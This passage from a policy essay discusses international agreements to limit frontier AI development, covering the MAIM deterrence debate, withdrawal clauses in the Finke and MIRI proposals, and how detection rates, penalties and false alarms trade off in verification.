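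A government might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistake this for a violation, and start a conflict. Or it might miss a new design and lose the race. A government that expects the winner to dominate the world will fear the second mistake more, so it will be tempted to act on weak evidence. Its rival knows this and may decide to attack first.

The commentary also suggests that the United States would see less than China would, because American laboratories are easier to infiltrate and China's government has more freedom to watch its own citizens. If so, Washington has more to gain from agreed inspections than Beijing does. Inspectors could enter declared sites openly instead of stealing information, which would help with the third and fourth problems but much less with algorithms.

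Another critic, David Abecassis, who also worked on the MIRI agreement, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that rivals need red lines they can recognize well before superintelligence is close, because a state that waits until AI is already improving itself may have no time left to respond. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), add that sabotage might only delay a project, whereas a nuclear power can be sure that retaliation would be devastating. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation worry about escalation, because a state that does nothing is usually safe under nuclear deterrence but has to attack a nuclear-armed rival in peacetime to make MAIM's threat credible.

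In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply that deterrence has never required perfect information or perfectly clear lines, that a very large project would be hard to hide, and that the alternatives to deterrence are more dangerous. The reply is convincing that a government could find a project, but less convincing that it could judge how close the project is to success, which it would need to know before it attacked.

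### Whether deterrence helps or hurts cooperation

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are undecided about MAIM. It could slow the largest projects, because they need big data centres that rivals can find. But algorithms and chips would keep improving, so developers would eventually need smaller sites, and the threat would lose its force. At best, deterrence would give governments time to negotiate and researchers time to make AI safer, so they think deterrence and cooperation might complement each other. But they also think deterrence could create so much hostility that cooperation becomes impossible.

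One concern is that better computer security could be dangerous. If developers learned to stop hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only remaining threat to them, and a false alarm could lead to a nuclear crisis. Racing to build AI could also lead to one, and it is unclear which is more dangerous.

The history of Iran's nuclear programme fits both possibilities. The Stuxnet attack did not prevent the 2015 agreement, though it probably did little to bring it about. In April 2021, an explosion damaged the enrichment plant at Natanz while diplomats in Vienna were trying to revive that agreement. Within days, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent for the first time. The talks continued, but the attack had given Iran a reason to move closer to a bomb.

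### Leaving the agreement

A state that no longer wants to keep an agreement can cheat or announce its withdrawal. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys how arms and environmental treaties handle withdrawal. Most let a member withdraw after a notice period, and arms treaties usually require it to cite "extraordinary events" that endanger its supreme interests. None sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose.

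For a limit on training compute, Finke recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. A party could leave earlier on four months' notice. He chose that period to give the signatories time to stay ahead if a state that had not signed began to build a data centre large enough to catch up. The fastest construction of such a site so far took about four months. If no outsider could catch up, he would omit the withdrawal clause.

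Under the MIRI agreement, a departing state would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or destroy its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It could still face Protective Actions after leaving. Scher and colleagues accept that these terms go beyond those in earlier treaties. They also mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips.

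Making the agreement easy to leave would probably make war less likely but an AI race more likely. If China announced that it would leave in four months, the United States could give notice the same day, and both could resume development at the same time. The agreement would end, but neither side would be caught unprepared.

The MIRI terms would prevent that race if the departing state obeyed them. But a state that must surrender its chips to leave has little reason to give notice. It would do better to stay in the agreement and cheat, or to expel the inspectors and dare the others to attack. Such harsh exit terms could therefore replace open withdrawals with secret breakouts, which are much more dangerous.

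Some past withdrawals from arms control treaties were followed by escalation, and others were not. The United States gave six months' notice in 2001 that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and Russia objected but did not treat the decision as an emergency. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would end the Washington Naval Treaty, and a naval race followed. North Korea's announcement in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty worsened the crisis over its nuclear program, and many governments still do not recognize its second withdrawal, in 2003.

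Finke does not say how parties should handle a withdrawal they consider illegitimate, the kind most likely to follow a finding of cheating. An accused state could give notice of withdrawal simply to escape a challenge inspection. The parties could reduce this problem by keeping every inspection right in force until the notice period ends, so that giving notice would not stop an inquiry already under way.

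### Weak penalties and dangerous ones

If penalties are weak, states may cheat. If they are strong, a false alarm could start a war. How serious this dilemma is depends largely on the inspectors. Suppose a successful cheat gains *G*, while a cheat whom inspectors catch in time gains nothing and suffers a penalty *P*. If inspectors catch cheats in time with probability *q*, cheating does not pay when

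*P* > *G*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

An honest state also faces the penalty whenever there is a false alarm. The table assumes that false alarms occur 5 per cent of the time and that the parties act on every alarm.

| Chance of catching a cheat in time | Smallest penalty that deters cheating | Honest state's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.33*G* | 0.117*G* |
| 60% | 0.67*G* | 0.033*G* |
| 90% | 0.11*G* | 0.006*G* |

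Raising the detection rate from 30 to 90 per cent allows a penalty about 21 times smaller, and an honest state's expected loss shrinks by the same factor. Better verification can therefore replace much of the punishment, but only if inspectors improve by seeing more rather than by accusing more readily. If they reached 60 per cent detection by letting false alarms rise to 20 per cent, the honest state's expected loss would be 0.133*G*, slightly more than with the original inspectors.

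But if *G* is world domination, there may be no economic penalty large enough to deter a violation, even at a detection rate of 90 per cent.

The obvious way to protect honest states is to respond in stages, which could begin before any alarm. Early in the process that Scher and colleagues imagine, the United States and China would notify each other of large training runs in advance. That would explain some suspicious activity and require almost nothing of either state. After an alarm, the accused state would explain itself, inspectors with wider access would check the explanation, and penalties would follow only if the inspectors confirmed a violation. As the earlier calculation about alarms showed, an independent second inspection can make it much less likely that an honest state will be attacked.

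The usual objection to a delay is that a cheat would use it to finish its work. An AI agreement may be able to prevent this in a way that most arms treaties cannot, because a data centre stops being dangerous when its power is cut. The If Anyone Builds It draft requires owners to power down chips whenever inspectors cannot be sure what the chips are doing, and requires inspectors to confirm that they stay off. The parties could use the same measure during a dispute. It would deny a cheat the extra time and set an honest state back by a few days of computing. Refusing to shut down would be strong evidence against a state. However, a shutdown would not stop work at an undiscovered site, and it would be hard to accept at a data centre that an army or a hospital relied on.

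Even without a shutdown, a six-day wait for inspectors is short compared with the several months that states have to respond in Gan's model. But Forethought's estimate for 2033 is that a breakout could succeed in two weeks, and the wait would take up nearly half of that time. By 2040, the breakout could be over before the accused state had acknowledged the complaint. Scher and colleagues hope their deadlines are short enough that governments will wait for a ruling before attacking, but they concede that no agreement can force governments to wait.

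The parties could gain time by setting the limit far below the level they fear. If a forbidden training run is still years of research away from superintelligence, they have time to consult, inspect twice and try sanctions first. The 10²⁴ limit seems to serve this purpose. But a low limit also prohibits more ordinary commercial work, so there would be more violations to investigate, most of them harmless. A low limit is therefore poorly suited to a rule that treats every breach as an attempt to build superintelligence.
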